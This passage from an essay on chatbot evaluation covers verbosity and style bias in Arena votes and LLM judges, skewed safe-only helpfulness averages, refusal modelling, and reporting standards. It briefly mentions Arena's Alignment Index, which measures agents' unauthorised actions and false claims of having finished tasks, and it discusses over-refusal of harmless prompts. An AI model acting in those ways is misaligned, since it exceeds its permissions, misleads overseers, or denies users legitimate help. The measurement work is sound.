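People seem to reward length for its own sake. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models and LLM judges against Arena votes, along with a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, picks the longer answer. On hard prompts, the baseline matched 59.8 percent of human votes, compared with 68.6 percent for the best judge. On problems with checkable answers, it was right 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

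The uncontrolled ranking probably puts too much weight on style, and the controlled ranking probably puts too little on content. The choice between them matters little for a model that places about the same in both. When controlling for style drops a model from 6th to 18th, as it did Grok-2 mini, someone should read a sample of the model's answers to see what the extra length contains.

### Averages over different prompts

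Some comparisons use no votes and score helpfulness only for safe answers. OpenAI's study of safe completions did this because helpfulness is not a merit in a guide to committing a crime. But if two models give unsafe answers to different prompts, their averages cover different sets of prompts. In this invented example, models C and D answer 100 prompts, and a judge rates the helpfulness of each safe answer from 1 to 4.

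| Prompts | C: safe answers | C: helpfulness | D: safe answers | D: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary | 50 | 3.6 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 50 dual-use | 45 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.0 |
| All 100 | 95 | 3.03 | 60 | 3.25 |

Model C is safer than Model D, and its safe answers are more helpful on both kinds of prompt, but Model D still has the higher average helpfulness. Safe answers to dual-use prompts score lower because they have to withhold something, and D's average excludes 40 of these prompts because D answered them unsafely.

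The remedy is to compare helpfulness only on prompts where both models are safe. Suppose C is safe on all ten dual-use prompts that D handles safely, and averages 2.4 on them. On the 60 prompts where both models are safe, C scores 3.40 and D scores 3.25, so C correctly ranks above D.

This comparison now ignores 40 prompts, all of them dual-use, so the developer should also report how often each combination of safe and unsafe responses occurred. Here both models were safe on 60 prompts, only C on 35, only D on none, and neither on 5. It is better to compare many models two at a time, because the set of prompts on which all of them are safe becomes small. If ten models were each safe on 90 percent of prompts, independently of one another, all ten would be safe on only about 35 percent.

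Leaving out unsafe responses distorts the comparison only to a limited extent when both models are usually safe. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 87 percent of one model's responses and 90 percent of the other's as safe or borderline safe. At those rates, the omission could shift the difference between the models by at most about 0.7 points on a four-point scale. If the rates were similar on malicious prompts, the omission cannot explain all of the gain there, which was more than a point.

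Arena made a related mistake in its scores for agents and corrected it in autumn 2026. One score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so it covered only sessions with a failure and gave no credit to a model that had none. Another covered only the turn after a user's correction, which gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass. The new versions count failures over all commands and score every turn that can be judged.

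### Estimating quality and refusals together

Researchers can build refusals into the model of how people choose, instead of correcting for them afterwards. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) does this with LMArena data. It uses a discrete choice model, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product from the options they pick. The model covers both the user's decision to make a risky request and their choice of the language model with the best response, given that some may refuse.

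They found that proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares, but also refuse more often than open-source ones. The proprietary models' stricter policies leave room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary models.

Suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 8 points to a user, an open model's are worth 5, and a refusal is worth nothing. Suppose also that the proprietary model refuses 60 percent of risky requests and the open model refuses 10 percent. On those requests, the proprietary model's responses are worth 3.2 points on average and the open model's are worth 4.5, so users with risky requests prefer the open model. If both models refused 10 percent, the proprietary model would average 7.2 points, and these users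 would prefer it, as other users already do.

An excellent but strict model and a mediocre but lenient one can get similar Arena scores. Controlling for style and refusals helps show whether a model ranks low because its answers are poor or because it often refuses. The adjusted scores still estimate what users want, not what is safe, and people who visit a site to compare chatbots may make different requests from ordinary customers.

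### Judges that put style above safety

Replacing voters with LLM judges does not solve the problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, without saying how to weigh the criteria. They measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

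| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high. The judge may have formed an overall opinion and repeated it under "style", in which case the correlation wouldn't show much about what caused that opinion. The lower correlation for safety is also hard to interpret. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, probably because few of the questions were dangerous, so safety could contribute little to the differences between models.

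Their second experiment is more direct because it changed the answers. They rewrote all of the top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and measured how far its score fell. Making the answers bland lowered the score by 8 percent, changing one important fact by 13 percent, compressing them as much as possible by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic by 96 percent. Since the judge penalized brevity so heavily, it would probably give curt refusals much lower scores too. The experiment shows that style outweighed factual accuracy, but it doesn't test whether style outweighed safety, because none of the rewrites made an answer unsafe.

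There is also some evidence from trained models that choosing the model with the higher judge score can mean choosing the less safe one. Adding DPO to a model trained on the Magpie dataset raised its judge score from 18.0 to 40.8 and its average on safety benchmarks from 43.9 to 48.9. A model trained on the Tulu data, also with DPO, was slightly safer at 51.0, but its judge score was only 12.4.

Other work partly supports these findings. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (not the 2026 study of the same name) found that raters were too lenient towards factual errors. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do, which is another reason not to use a single judge. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges only which response was safer, wordiness hardly affected their choices, although apologies did. The strong preference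 for style may therefore come largely from asking for one overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues also tested only one benchmark, and warn against assuming that all LLM-judge benchmarks behave the same way.

They recommend more targeted benchmarks, and Arena has since added some. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy, and in October it launched an Alignment Index covering 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished a task. Neither the ranking nor the index measures whether a chatbot refuses harmless questions.

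### What a comparison should report

A fair comparison needs at least four results for each model, all from the same prompts where possible. One is the share of unsafe responses to harmful and dual-use prompts, along with their severity, as scored by a judge that has passed the apology test. Another is the refusal rate on harmless prompts only, reported separately for each topic.

The quality comparison should use only prompts where both models responded safely, and should report the number of those prompts and how often only one model was safe. It should score style and helpfulness separately. It should also include required refusals, since otherwise it would not show that one model declines considerately and the other in one curt line.

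The report should give users' or judges' preferences with and without style control, list the features it controls for and their coefficients, and explain how it treats refusals. For models A and B, it would include both 46.0 and 47.8 percent, A's refusal rate of 10 percent, and the share of those refusals that the policy required.
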